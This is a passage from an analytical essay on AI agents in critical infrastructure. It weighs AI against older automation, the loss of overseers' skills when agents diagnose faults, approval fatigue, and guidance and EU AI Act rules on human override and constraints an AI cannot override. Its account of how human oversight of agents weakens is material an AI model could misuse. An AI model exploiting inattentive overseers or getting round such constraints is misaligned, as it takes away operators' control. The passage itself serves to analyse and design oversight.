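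In the cooling and diagnosis examples, the AI has a narrow job, and either fixed limits or engineers can stop its output from causing serious harm. Waymo's cars have much more freedom, but the company has evidence for them from hundreds of millions of miles of driving. A company that wants an agent to manage its whole network has neither those safeguards nor that much evidence at first.

### Do older failures predict AI's failures?

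Some argue that AI inherits every weakness of older automation and adds new ones. A learned controller that relied on the tank's stuck sensor would overflow the tank just as the formula did. AI programs also need electricity, network addresses and updates, so outages like those at AWS and CrowdStrike can stop them too. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, add that AI can handle variation that resembles its training data but may behave unpredictably in a cascading failure, of which it has seen few examples.

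The argument is right about shared causes, but "every weakness" goes too far. A model that also received the flow in and out of the tank could detect that the level should be rising and stop relying on the sensor. A fixed rule that compared the two flows could do the same, so this is partly an argument for better measurements. Fixed rules also fail in situations their designers didn't foresee, as Spain's automatic disconnections did. Sharma and Pursiainen present no measurements, so they can't show that AI would have done worse there.

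The opposing argument is that AI may notice and repair faults faster than people. Some earlier cases support this. Software that read the error emails Knight Capital ignored, or compared the calls that Optus's call centre received, might have alerted staff before most of the damage occurred, though somebody would still have had to act on the alert.

AI monitoring would have made little difference in other cases. NATS's two systems and Spain's grid each failed in less than half a minute. Warning CrowdStrike sooner would have protected only the computers that hadn't yet received the faulty file. Post Office managers already knew of hundreds of shortfalls and refused to draw the obvious conclusion that the software was at fault. AI monitoring is therefore most useful against slow failures that leave scattered traces, in organisations willing to act on what it finds.

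Supporters of AI also object that lists of failures leave out the successes. This is true, but the lists leave out most failures too. If agents had completed a billion tasks with high autonomy, the 242 recorded incidents would amount to one in about 4 million tasks. If only one failure in 1,000 reached a public database, the true rate would be one in about 4,000. Both assumptions are invented, and the one about reporting alone changes the answer a thousandfold. Such lists can show how agents fail, but an organisation has to count its own tasks to learn how often they do.

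The people who handle the remaining faults may also get worse at it, which weakens the argument for faster repair. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's ironies to agents and argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight needs. Agents ask for approval so often that users stop reading the requests. In one study they cite, experienced programmers trusted an agent to follow its stated plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also fear a feedback loop in which developers train later models on the judgments of inattentive overseers.

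Their position paper draws some of its evidence from people's descriptions of their own work and from tasks such as writing essays, which are very different from restoring a failed network. The experiment with 747 pilots is closer to that kind of work. It found that the pilots' thinking skills had declined more than their handling of the controls. Older automation left most diagnosis to people, but an agent that diagnoses faults takes over the skill that declined most in those pilots. The concern therefore seems well founded, even though there is little direct evidence for it.

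The benefits of adding AI can outweigh the loss of engineers' skills. Suppose a company has 100 failures a year and engineers fix each in 60 minutes, for a total of 6,000 minutes of disruption. The company then adds an AI that fixes 90 of them in 10 minutes each. The engineers, now out of practice, need 180 minutes for each of the other ten, but total disruption still falls to 2,700 minutes.

| | Fixed by AI | Fixed by engineers | Total disruption |
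|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | None | 100 × 60 minutes | 6,000 minutes |
| With AI, engineers out of practice | 90 × 10 minutes | 10 × 180 minutes | 2,700 minutes |
| With AI, engineers also take 9 of the easier faults | 81 × 10 minutes | 19 × 60 minutes | 1,950 minutes |

The second row is clearly better than the first for an online shop. It is far worse for a plant where damage becomes permanent after two hours, because permanent losses rise from none to ten a year. The third row is based on the assumption that handling nine easier faults a year will keep the engineers as quick as before. That may be optimistic, but a company can test it by timing the engineers.

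Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar measures, including adding pauses that make overseers think, rotating overseers before they tire, and preserving their ability to do the work themselves. All of these give up some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

### What guidance and law require

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia and several other countries published non-binding advice titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies ask plant operators to understand the risks particular to AI and to use it only where it meets a specific need better than the alternatives. Operators should also set rules for testing and responsibility, keep people in charge, and make sure the plant can continue safely if the AI fails. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions.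 They also prefer sending data out of the plant for an AI to analyse, without giving the AI a permanent way back in. Under this advice, an AI could monitor the tank, but an agent that rewrites the controller would be hard to justify.

Sharma and Pursiainen describe a 2024 report by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC that covers the use of non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. A learned model could then set the tank's valve, as long as it had no access to the float switch or the separate valve that shuts off the inflow.

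Sharma and Pursiainen would let AI act alone where people are too slow, such as when balancing a grid within milliseconds. They would have people supervise routine operation, approve each step in restoring a failed service, and set the goals in a crisis. Human approval adds relatively little delay when restoration takes many hours, as it did in Spain. NBN Co's agent restores service without approval, but it handles only one kind of fault and can reverse its own fix, so it seems a reasonable exception.

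The EU's AI Act, which is binding, counts AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act doesn't forbid these systems from running fully automatically, but their makers must design them so that people can understand their limits, watch for anomalies, override them and stop them. Where appropriate, the makers must also build in constraints that the system can't override. The people who oversee a system need suitable competence, training and authority, and must be able to stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much.

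These duties don't apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses such as critical infrastructure, and the later one covers AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the oversight rules suit agents, which companies build to work largely without people. The Act is written as if a system's limits and risks stay fairly stable after release, but an agent's risks change whenever someone gives it a new tool or password. Many agents also won't count as high-risk under the Act, because the classification depends mainly on a system's purpose. Even after 2027, the oversight rules probably wouldn't cover an agent that maintains a tool for tracking cloud spending, as Kiro did.
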